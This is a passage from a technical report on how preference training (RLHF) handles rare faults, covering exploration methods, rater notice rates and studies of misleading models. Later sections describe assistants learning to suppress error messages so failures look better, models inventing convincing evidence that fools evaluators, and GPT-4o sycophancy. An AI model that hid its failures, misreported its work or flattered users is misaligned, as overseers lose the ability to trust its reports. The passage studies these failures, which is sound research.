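Earlier regret bounds for general reward functions multiply the main term by 1/σ′ at the largest possible gap, which is about 3,000 for a gap of 8. Earlier work had removed this factor for linear rewards, and Zhang and colleagues remove it from the main term for general reward functions. It remains in a second term that grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. They consider SE-POPO a different kind of result because its inner loop measures win rates against a fixed opponent. But SE-POPO's final theorem bounds the reward shortfall of the policy it returns, so their advance over it mainly concerns regret during learning.

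The surviving part is very large. For linear rewards between −B and B, with m features per response, the bound after T comparisons is roughly

m√(BT) + m²B² / σ′(2B)²

With B = 4, the largest gap is 8 and 1/σ′(8)² is about 9 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term exceeds the second only after about 5 × 10¹⁵ · m² comparisons, so the exponential part dominates the guarantee at any realistic labelling budget.

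The algorithm is also hard to run, since every round requires an exact search over responses and reward functions together. It avoids saturation on severe failures by moving away from them. Once the labels show that a response is bad, the algorithm is unlikely to compare it again, so the severity of the failure remains largely unknown.

### Choosing the prompt as well

The procedures so far use whatever prompts they are given. Active Preference Optimization (APO), from Das and colleagues, chooses the prompt and both responses. It uses the linear reward model from the previous section.

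1. Fit the feature weights to the labels so far.
2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain.
3. Choose the prompt whose pair has the greatest uncertainty, and have a rater label that pair.
4. Repeat. After the last comparison, average the weight estimates from all rounds and answer each prompt with the highest-scoring response.

Write z for the difference between the features of the two responses. The uncertainty of a pair is

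√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ σ′(estimated gap) · z zᵀ

The sum runs over earlier comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. A pair is uncertain if its responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not. The slope of σ again determines how much each earlier comparison reduces the uncertainty, so one with an estimated gap of 8 reduces it about a six-hundredth as much as one with a gap of 1.

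APO is better suited to rare faults than the optimistic methods because it chooses pairs that differ in unfamiliar ways, whether the differences seem good or bad. If a feature marks a dangerous dose and no earlier pair varied it, APO will favour a pair with one safe and one dangerous answer. Das and colleagues also criticise methods that pick the second response at random, since the first will nearly always win and the label will provide little information.

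However, APO can only choose from existing responses. The practical version ranks a fixed pool of prompts, each with two responses. It also leaves out the slope of σ to save computation, so a saturated comparison reduces the estimated uncertainty as much as an informative one.

Das and colleagues first tested this version with GPT-2 on film reviews. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. The second test used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In both tests, the final policies beat those from random selection 60 to 40. The second test favours APO somewhat, because the researchers filled more than half of the training pool with near ties, where careful selection matters most. Models supplied the reward in both tests, so neither shows how APO works with human raters.

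### One odd prompt among a million

Das and colleagues also prove that drawing prompts uniformly at random can leave a policy badly wrong on one of them. Their proof constructs a simple example, with, say, N = 1,000,000 prompts and T = 10,000 comparisons. Every prompt has the same two responses, A and B, and A is always better. Each response has two features, and z is the feature difference between A and B.

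- For 999,999 ordinary prompts, z = (1, 0).
- For one odd prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2).
- The true weights are θ* = α · (1/2, √3/2), where α = 2 log(N − 1) ≈ 27.6.

Multiplying the features by the weights shows that A is better by α/2 on an ordinary prompt and by α · (−1/4 + 3/4) = α/2 on the odd prompt. A is therefore about 13.8 points better on every prompt. The proof has four steps.

1. The chance that all 10,000 draws are ordinary prompts is (1 − 1/N)^T, or about 99%.
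2. With a gap of log(N − 1), the rater prefers A with probability exactly 1 − 1/N. Given step 1, the chance that A wins every comparison is again (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. The chance that both events happen is (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N = 98%.
4. In that case, the labels depend only on the first weight, and a larger first weight always fits them better. The learner may choose any weights whose overall length is at most α, so it puts the whole allowance on the first and estimates (α, 0). On the odd prompt, this estimate gives A a reward difference of −α/2, so the learned policy picks B.

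With probability at least 98%, the policy therefore gives the worse response to the odd prompt and loses 13.8 points. The reward model favors B there as strongly as it should favor A, because the rule it learned from the ordinary prompts ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Choosing the responses more carefully can't help, since every prompt has only two.

Choosing the prompt differently would help. In this example, APO compares the odd prompt by its second round at the latest, because an ordinary comparison gives no information about the odd prompt's second feature. One win for A on each kind of prompt is then enough to recover θ* exactly. APO works so well here because the features identify the odd prompt, but a real model's features may make an unusual medical question look like thousands of ordinary ones.

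The 13.8-point loss counts in full under the worst-prompt measure that Das and colleagues use. Averaged over the million prompts, it is about 0.00001 points, so a developer who looked at average reward would see almost nothing wrong. If users sent the prompts equally often, a model that answered 10 million prompts a day would still give the bad answer about 10 times a day.

### Google DeepMind's experiment with uncertain pairs

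The largest recent test of deliberate exploration, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), applies it to responses but not to prompts. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science, another 1,000 for tuning, and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

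A reward model simulated the raters. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the difference in scores into the probability that one would be preferred to the other, and drew the label at random with that probability.

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

- Offline RLHF collected all its comparisons from the initial model.
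- Periodic RLHF retrained the model after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, then collected more.
- Online RLHF updated the reward model and the policy after every batch, and had raters compare two responses picked at random from 16.
- Information-directed exploration worked like online RLHF but chose the pair by its uncertainty.

For each batch, information-directed exploration goes through the following steps.

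1. Draw 64 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, have 100 versions of the reward model estimate the chance that one response beats the other.
3. Send the rater the pair on which these estimates vary most.
4. Update the reward model with the new labels, and use its scores to update the policy.

The 100 versions share almost all of the network. Each adds a small part with fixed random weights and another that learns from the labels. The versions tend to agree where the labels settle the answer and to disagree elsewhere. In one example, the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The versions disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral.". Passive sampling could easily have chosen the first pair for labeling.

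The policy update also contains a constant that slightly raises the probability of sampled responses. Without it, performance improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a separate reward model, but the results were not competitive.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Performance here is the win rate against the initial model, according to the same simulated rater. Choosing uncertain pairs doesn't account for the whole reduction in labels, since online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF.

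The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's results and extended both curves to predict that a million labels with exploration would match a billion offline labels. That prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the data cover. The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, although the paper omits details needed to reproduce it.

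The experiment can't show what human raters miss. If the simulated rater fails to recognise a dangerous dose, the error affects both the training labels and the final evaluation. The evaluation would also be unlikely to detect a fault that appears once in 10,000 responses, since it uses one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

The selection rule has a mixed effect on severe failures. If some versions of the reward model score the faulty response higher and others score it lower, the pair has a high variance and is likely to reach a rater. Once every version scores it far lower, the variance almost disappears. Estimated gaps of 6 and 10 points both imply a win rate above 99.7%, so the algorithm stops requesting labels that would show which estimate is right. This saves labels sensibly if the developer only needs to know that the response is bad. But if the shared part of the network represents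 5 mg and 50 mg almost identically, all 100 versions may agree, and the algorithm will not select the pair.

The rule also works only with the 16 responses it receives. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work. They sample each token from the model's five most likely, so if a dangerous dose requires a less likely token, that dose can't appear in any comparison, however many labels the developer buys. A released model that samples from all tokens could still produce it.

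## Counting how often a rare failure enters a comparison

Under passive sampling, the failure rate p and the number of comparisons N determine how many comparisons can expose a fault. We assume, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does, that the two responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. Each comparison has three possible outcomes.

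- Neither response contains the fault, with probability (1 − p)².
- Both responses contain it, with probability p².
- Exactly one contains it, with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

N comparisons contain an average of 2p(1 − p)N informative pairs, which are pairs with exactly one faulty response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, generalize this to G answers that a checker marks right or wrong. All G answers get the same mark with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p) when G = 2.

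To see why a pair with two faulty responses doesn't help, write the reward of a response as s(y) − c·f(y). Here f(y) is 1 if the response contains the fault and 0 if it doesn't, c is the cost of the fault, and s(y) covers everything else. The label depends only on the difference in reward:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = s(y₁) − s(y₂) − c · (f(y₁) − f(y₂))

If both responses contain the fault, the last bracket is zero and c drops out. A rater who sees the same dangerous dose in both responses picks the clearer one, whether the fault lowers a response's score by 0 or 1,000 points. If the two doses differ, the label may show that one is worse, but not that both are unacceptable.

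These pairs can still teach the model other things. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers to reasoning problems. The model scored 57.26% after training on pairs where the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and 57.09% after training on pairs where both were wrong. It probably learned from differences in reasoning quality. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, adding pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses made a safety reward model less accurate.

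### The count for 50,000 comparisons

The table applies the formula to the running example, with N = 50,000 and 10 million responses a day after release. The figures are this report's own calculations, not measurements, and the last column assumes that training leaves p unchanged.

| Failure rate p | Informative pairs | Pairs where both fail | Chance of no informative pair | Failures per day after release |
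|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 5 | almost 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 25,000 | 12,500 | almost 0 | 5 million |
| 99 in 100 | 990 | 49,005 | almost 0 | 9.9 million |
| Every response | 0 | 50,000 | 100% | 10 million |

The dangerous dose, at 1 in 10,000, appears in about ten informative pairs, so raters have about ten chances to reject it, if they notice it. A one-in-a-million fault will probably not appear in any. A developer would need 1.5 million comparisons for a 95% chance of at least one informative pair with that fault, and few collections are that large. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), enough for roughly three informative pairs at that rate.

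The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a fault in 99% of responses produces informative pairs at the same rate as a fault in 1%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a case close to the bottom of the table. The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With the first prompt format, a small model answered only 0.08% of school mathematics problems correctly. All eight answers in a group were therefore wrong with probability 0.994, and almost no group provided a training signal. With another prompt format, the success rate rose to 18.3%, and 80% of groups contained both right and wrong answers.

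Giving rare successes more weight helps only if the model produces some. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to do this, but its update is still zero for any problem on which every sampled answer fails. A developer can find a fault that appears in every response by reading a few of them, provided that someone recognises it as a fault, but will almost never find a one-in-a-million fault that way.

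### Rare prompts and rare responses

The table assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate. In practice, some prompts are much more likely to trigger a fault. If p_x is the failure rate on prompt x and p̄ is the average over prompts, the share of informative pairs is

average of 2p_x(1 − p_x) = 2p̄(1 − p̄) − 2 · variance of p_x

For a given average failure rate, the more the rate varies between prompts, the fewer informative pairs there are. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows four faults that all have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

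| Prompts that can trigger the fault | Failure rate on those prompts | Such prompts among 50,000 | Informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 9 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5 | 0 |

Each of these faults would occur about 1,000 times a day after release. In the last row, raters see about ten faulty responses, but always paired with each other, so no label can count against the fault. Collecting more comparisons on the triggering prompt doesn't help, because both responses would still fail. Das and colleagues' odd prompt in the previous section was different because one of its two responses was good, and a single comparison could reveal it.

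Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p_x the elicitation probability of a prompt in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They studied requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Many requests had a small but non-zero chance of producing harmful output, often below 1%, and the risk was often concentrated in the requests most likely to produce it. Real faults may therefore lie between the first and last rows, although ordinary medical questions could behave differently from requests designed to cause harm.

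### Measurements of shared failures

Several datasets record how often both responses to a prompt are unsafe. In Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2, 18% of pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic). The next table compares the share of informative pairs in each dataset with the share the formula predicts if every prompt has the same failure rate. The percentages for the two public datasets were calculated from the published counts.

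| Dataset | Unsafe responses | Predicted informative pairs | Actual informative pairs | Both responses unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety data | 44% | 49% | 18% | 35% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90% | 18% | 16% | 82% |
| HH-RLHF | 10% | 18% | 10% | 5% |

Meta's data contain far fewer informative pairs than predicted, which suggests that unsafe responses cluster on particular prompts. Part of the gap arises because Meta left out pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. But this could explain the whole gap only if Meta had dropped more than 60 such pairs for every 100 pairs it kept. Raters would then have chosen the unsafe response more than three times as often as the safe one, which is implausible. The two responses also came from different model variants, which should have increased the number of informative pairs.

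We can't tell from these datasets how often an ordinary fault appears in both responses, because many of their prompts were written to provoke unsafe answers. *Preferred, Not Safer*, a 2026 study of clinical comparisons, is closer to the running example. In 39% to 46% of votes, the preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one on a given safety criterion. These votes include both ties and cases where the preferred answer scored lower, so it is unknown how many of them involve a failure shared by both answers.

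Mathematics problems allow a cleaner count. Bay and Yearick used records of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempting each of 215,608 problems 64 times. Of the groups of four answers, 59% were all right or all wrong, which implies that slightly more than three quarters of pairs would be both right or both wrong. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick conclude that no group size would help with either set, but a model that solves a problem a few per cent of the time could also fail 64 times in a row.

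Training can make reward differences within a group rarer. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the share of groups of eight with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. When rewards are identical, only the KL penalty still moves the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 problems that a model always or never solved in 512 attempts. If the model inherited a universal fault from the reference policy, the penalty pulls it back towards that fault.

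Repeated attempts at a prompt can help if the failure isn't quite universal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 prompts through five training runs, and every prompt produced mixed results at least once. Asghari and colleagues used each training prompt only once, so a prompt that happened to produce two faulty responses was not tried again.

As models grow, comparing pairs of their answers may fail to reveal a larger share of their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much less common as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.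 The test somewhat overstates the problem for preference training, partly because a low sampling temperature made the answers more alike. Also, if a model gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that error would count as self-consistent 46% of the time, even though the two answers would differ in nearly one pair in ten.

Different models seldom make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A response from a second model is therefore more likely to contrast with such an error than a second sample from the first model.

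### Truncated sampling

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, but developers often exclude the least likely ones when they sample. Suppose the model is about to write a dose in milligrams. It gives "5" a probability of 0.90, "10" 0.05, "2" 0.03, "4" 0.01 and "6" 0.005. "50", which would be a dangerous dose, comes sixth at 0.0001. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines four common rules for deciding which tokens to keep.

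- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 5, it keeps everything down to "6".
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. At 0.95, it keeps "5" and "10".
- Min-p keeps tokens that are at least a given fraction as likely as the top one. At 5%, it also keeps "5" and "10".
- ε-sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability. At 0.001, it keeps the same five tokens as top-k.

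Under all four rules, "50" never appears in the comparisons, but a released model that samples from the full vocabulary writes it once in every 10,000 such answers. A low temperature in the comparisons has nearly the same effect as the rules. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which reduces the chance of "50" to about 1 in 80 million.

Truncation doesn't remove every rare fault, because a dangerous answer can still appear if it consists of individually likely tokens. The opposite mismatch is also possible. Asghari and colleagues used their five-token limit only in training and always took the single most likely token during evaluation, so a fault in the less likely tokens could appear in comparisons but never in the evaluated answers.

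Papers differ on whether to truncate sampling during training. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced a training method that gives tokens outside the top-p set zero probability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using top-p sampling in reinforcement learning to avoid training on extremely unlikely tokens, and excluding the same tokens when calculating the update. In an ordinary update, making one token more likely takes probability from all the others, including "50". With the exclusion, the reward does not directly affect "50", though changes elsewhere in the network may still affect it. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead turned truncation off so that every token could appear during training.

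Filtering after sampling can also remove useful pairs. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, quoted in the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company filtered out "samples with similar responses" before training its reward model. Two answers that differ only in the dose would be ideal evidence about the dose, but such a filter might discard them.

### What the counts assume

The formula assumes that both responses are independent draws from one policy. If they come from policies with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the share of informative pairs becomes p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). XPO, for example, pairs a current response with one from the reference policy. If training has reduced the fault from 1 in 10,000 responses under the reference policy to 1 in a million, another 50,000 pairs of current responses would contain 0.1 informative pairs on average, while 50,000 XPO pairs would contain about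 five. The tables also hold p fixed throughout collection, so they overstate the number of informative pairs if training makes a rare fault rarer during that time.

The daily failure counts assume that users send the same mix of prompts that the developer used in training. If users ask about doses ten times as often as in the training prompts, a fault confined to those questions will occur ten times as often as estimated from the comparisons. Jones and colleagues make a similar assumption about test and deployment prompts. They note that data from a beta test can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time.

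Finally, the model must behave the same way in training and in use. Besides a different sampling rule, a released model may have different instructions, longer conversations or access to web search. If a fault appears only when the model searches the web, and no comparison involves a search, the fault's rate in training is zero however often users encounter it.

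## What the label says when raters miss the failure

An informative pair counts against a fault only if the rater notices the fault. Otherwise the label depends on the other differences between the two responses, which may favor the faulty one. For example, an answer that states an exact but dangerous dose can look more helpful than one that tells the patient to ask a pharmacist.

Suppose the faulty response wins 60% of informative pairs when the rater misses the fault, and 5% when the rater sees it. With a notice rate of d, its overall win rate is

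0.60 · (1 − d) + 0.05 · d = 0.60 − 0.55d

Training makes the fault rarer only if this is below one half, which requires d to be above 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. If d is lower than that, training makes the fault more common.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate w corresponds to a reward difference of log(w / (1 − w)). The exact solution multiplies the odds of the fault by e^(difference / β). The next table applies both formulas to the running example, with β = 0.2 and a starting rate of 1,000 failures a day.

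| Notice rate d | Faulty response wins | Learned reward difference | Failure rate multiplied by | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −2.94 | 0.0000004 | one every seven years |
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 | 0.27 | 270 |
| 18.2% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 54.5% | +0.18 | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 | 7.6 | 7,600 |

Raters who catch 30% of the faults provide much less than 30% of the correction. The learned penalty is 0.26 instead of 2.94, and more than a quarter of the failures remain. A smaller β strengthens whichever preference the labels encode. At β = 0.1, the 270 failures a day fall to 73, but the 2,500 a day rise to about 6,100.

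The threshold depends mainly on how attractive the faulty response is when raters miss the fault. If it wins 55% of the pairs in which they miss it, d only has to exceed 10%. At 70% the threshold is 31%, and at 90% it is 47%. If the fault doesn't make the response more attractive, any d above zero is enough. Feedback is therefore most likely to reinforce faults that make an answer look better, such as false precision or unjustified confidence.

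The table also assumes enough informative pairs to measure the win rate accurately, but the running example has only about ten. At d = 30%, the faulty response wins more than half of ten pairs about 23% of the time. Reducing that risk to 2% takes about 240 informative pairs, or about 1.2 million comparisons for a fault that appears once in 10,000 responses.

### Measured notice rates

The closest recent measurements come from other kinds of rating work. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors planted in the output of an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Asked how far they agreed with each result, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives (the judge reported something that wasn't there) and 40% of false negatives (the judge missed something).

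A notice rate of 44% is well above the 18% threshold, but false alarms raise that threshold. Suppose raters also see an imaginary fault in 10% of sound responses, and that a response wins only 5% of the time when it is the only one that seems faulty. If both responses seem faulty, or neither does, the one that is actually faulty wins 60% of the time, as before. The threshold rises from 18% to about 25%, and at d = 44% the learned penalty falls from 0.58 to 0.40.

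Raters don't always change their ratings when they notice a failure, either. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%). In a comparison, a rater who spots the dangerous dose but still prefers the clearer answer gives the same label as one who missed it. The d in the formula should therefore count only the times when noticing the failure changes the rater's choice.

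Evidence from translation suggests that raters miss many errors on a single pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed translations in which someone had already marked errors. The average number of marked errors rose, even when raters were revising their own work. On the first pass, human raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as automatic systems. Some of the extra marks may be false alarms, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about replacing human raters with models.

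The share of rare faults that raters notice could be lower than these figures. About a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* involved a planted error, so the experts encountered errors often. A rater who would encounter a dangerous dose in one of every 5,000 comparisons has much less reason to check for it.

### Why more labels do not help

If raters miss a fault too often, collecting more of the same labels doesn't solve the problem. Consider two possible worlds.

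- In world A, one response contains a lethal dose. Raters notice it 10% of the time, and the response wins 54.5% of its comparisons.
- In world B, the same response is safe. Raters see everything that matters, and they prefer its style 54.5% of the time.

If the labels follow the same probabilities in both worlds, so does the policy that training produces. If the algorithm favours this response with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so the algorithm is wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

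More labels only make the estimated win rate more precise. With 100 informative pairs, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the algorithm can't reliably distinguish 54.5% from 50%. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, making it almost certain that raters prefer the response. Raters prefer it in both worlds, but in world A, learning that preference leads to more lethal doses.

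Deliberate exploration doesn't solve this problem. If every pair has the same label probabilities in both worlds, the algorithm will choose the same pairs and receive the same labels.

A win rate of 43.5% could come from a lethal fault that raters notice 30% of the time, or from a minor one that they always notice and mildly dislike. The learned penalty of 0.26 is correct for the minor fault but far too small for the lethal one. To distinguish the two, the developer has to change what raters can see, for example by giving them a tool that checks doses.

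### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the simple model, raters overlook something they could have seen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses cases where raters can't see all of the model's work. For example, an AI assistant may run hundreds of commands on a computer while the rater sees only a log file.

Write s for what the assistant did and o for what the rater saw. The rater has a belief B(s | o) about what probably happened, and compares two pieces of work by their expected value under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise. Lang and colleagues show that if each s always produces the same o, standard RLHF with unlimited labels learns

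G_obs(s) = the average true value of everything the rater thinks could have produced o

instead of the true value G(s). The trained policy therefore maximises how good its work looks. For any policy, the two are related by

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, both relative to the policy that is really best.

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better and raters overestimate it more.
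- Overjustification means that the policy is worse in truth and raters underestimate it less.

They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, at least one of these failures must occur. The equation above shows why. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its average overestimate minus its average underestimate must be larger. This requires a larger overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, a smaller underestimate, which is overjustification, or both. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on raters' beliefs and doesn't require intent.

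In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers for 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the rater dislikes the concealment.

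Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the assistant is as likely to have stopped after installing the drivers as to have hidden a failure.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Both ways of trying CUDA are worth 11 points when it works. When it fails, the total is −4 if the failure is logged and −5 if it is hidden. But the rater sees only a silent log, which could also come from an outcome worth 1, and values it at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 points better than reporting it, and RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to assign a probability of more than 5/6 (83%) to a hidden failure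 whenever the log is silent. This probability plays much the same role as the notice rate, but its threshold is considerably higher.

Raters can also be too suspicious. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that choice at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the result has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF selects it. This is called overjustification, because the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to avoid a silent log that the rater would distrust.

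Lang and colleagues then test giving the algorithm an exact model of what raters see and believe. In four small simulations where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, this correction found the right one in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, the labels would stay the same even with 20 points added to the reward for success with suppressed errors and 20 subtracted from the reward for success with normal logging. An algorithm that inferred these altered rewards would learn to suppress errors.

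Their general theorem covers all such cases. Even with unlimited labels and a perfect model of the rater, two reward functions are indistinguishable if the difference between the values they give has the same average under the rater's belief for every possible observation. Worlds A and B are a simple case. Sometimes no such ambiguity exists, and then small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In practice, though, a developer would have to know what each rater believes about everything the rater can't see.

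### When training makes faults harder to notice

So far d has been the same for every instance of a fault, but some instances are more obvious than others. Suppose raters always notice 30% of the faulty responses and never notice the other 70%. The overall notice rate is still 30%, and in the first table that notice rate reduced the failure rate to 27% of its starting level.

This time, training at β = 0.2 nearly eliminates the obvious faults, which win only 5% of their comparisons. The hidden faults win 60% and become 7.6 times as common. The overall failure rate rises to 5.3 times its starting level, and raters notice almost none of the remaining faults. This requires a reward model that can distinguish hidden faults from obvious ones, but it doesn't require any intent to mislead.

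*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become worse at spotting a model's errors after the model goes through RLHF. The study used two tasks, with 250 questions each.

- In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
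- In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a program. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' responses. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

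| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF in all three cases, by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. They did worse than chance on the model trained with the task-specific reward model, judging 58.5% of its answers incorrectly.

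The trained models' errors also looked different. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less than the original model did. In the programming task, the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first test.

If we count every rejected wrong answer as a noticed fault, the notice rate in the first row fell from 59% to 35%. In the simple model, this drop reduces the learned penalty from 0.97 to 0.37. The true notice rates are probably lower, because some evaluators must have rejected a wrong answer by guessing.

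### The re-examination of Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious bugs in the code behind these results. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment doesn't show how much this incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

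The main problem is that neither the policy nor the reward models in the reading task had the information they needed. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before the policy received it. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. As a result, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only score arguments on whether they sounded right. In the re-run, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

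They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, although their appendix gives 36% and 70%. When they kept the new model but again left out the text missing from the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance rather than falling as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on other details too.

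According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing information as a deliberate imitation of raters who lack time to check everything. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention this aim and presented the training as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings. The 24.1-point increase comes from another, though its reward model had the same defect. On the programming task they made only small checks, which found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also didn't repeat the human study. Their corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would miss more of those errors than before.

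Wen and colleagues' human evaluators did have the passages, so their results are still useful evidence that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF causes a large increase. Together, the two experiments fit the notice-rate model fairly well. A reward model without access to the passage has a notice rate near zero for false claims about it, so training rewards plausible arguments. Training improves accuracy once the reward model can check those claims.

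### Sycophancy

A fault can be common and still escape correction. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

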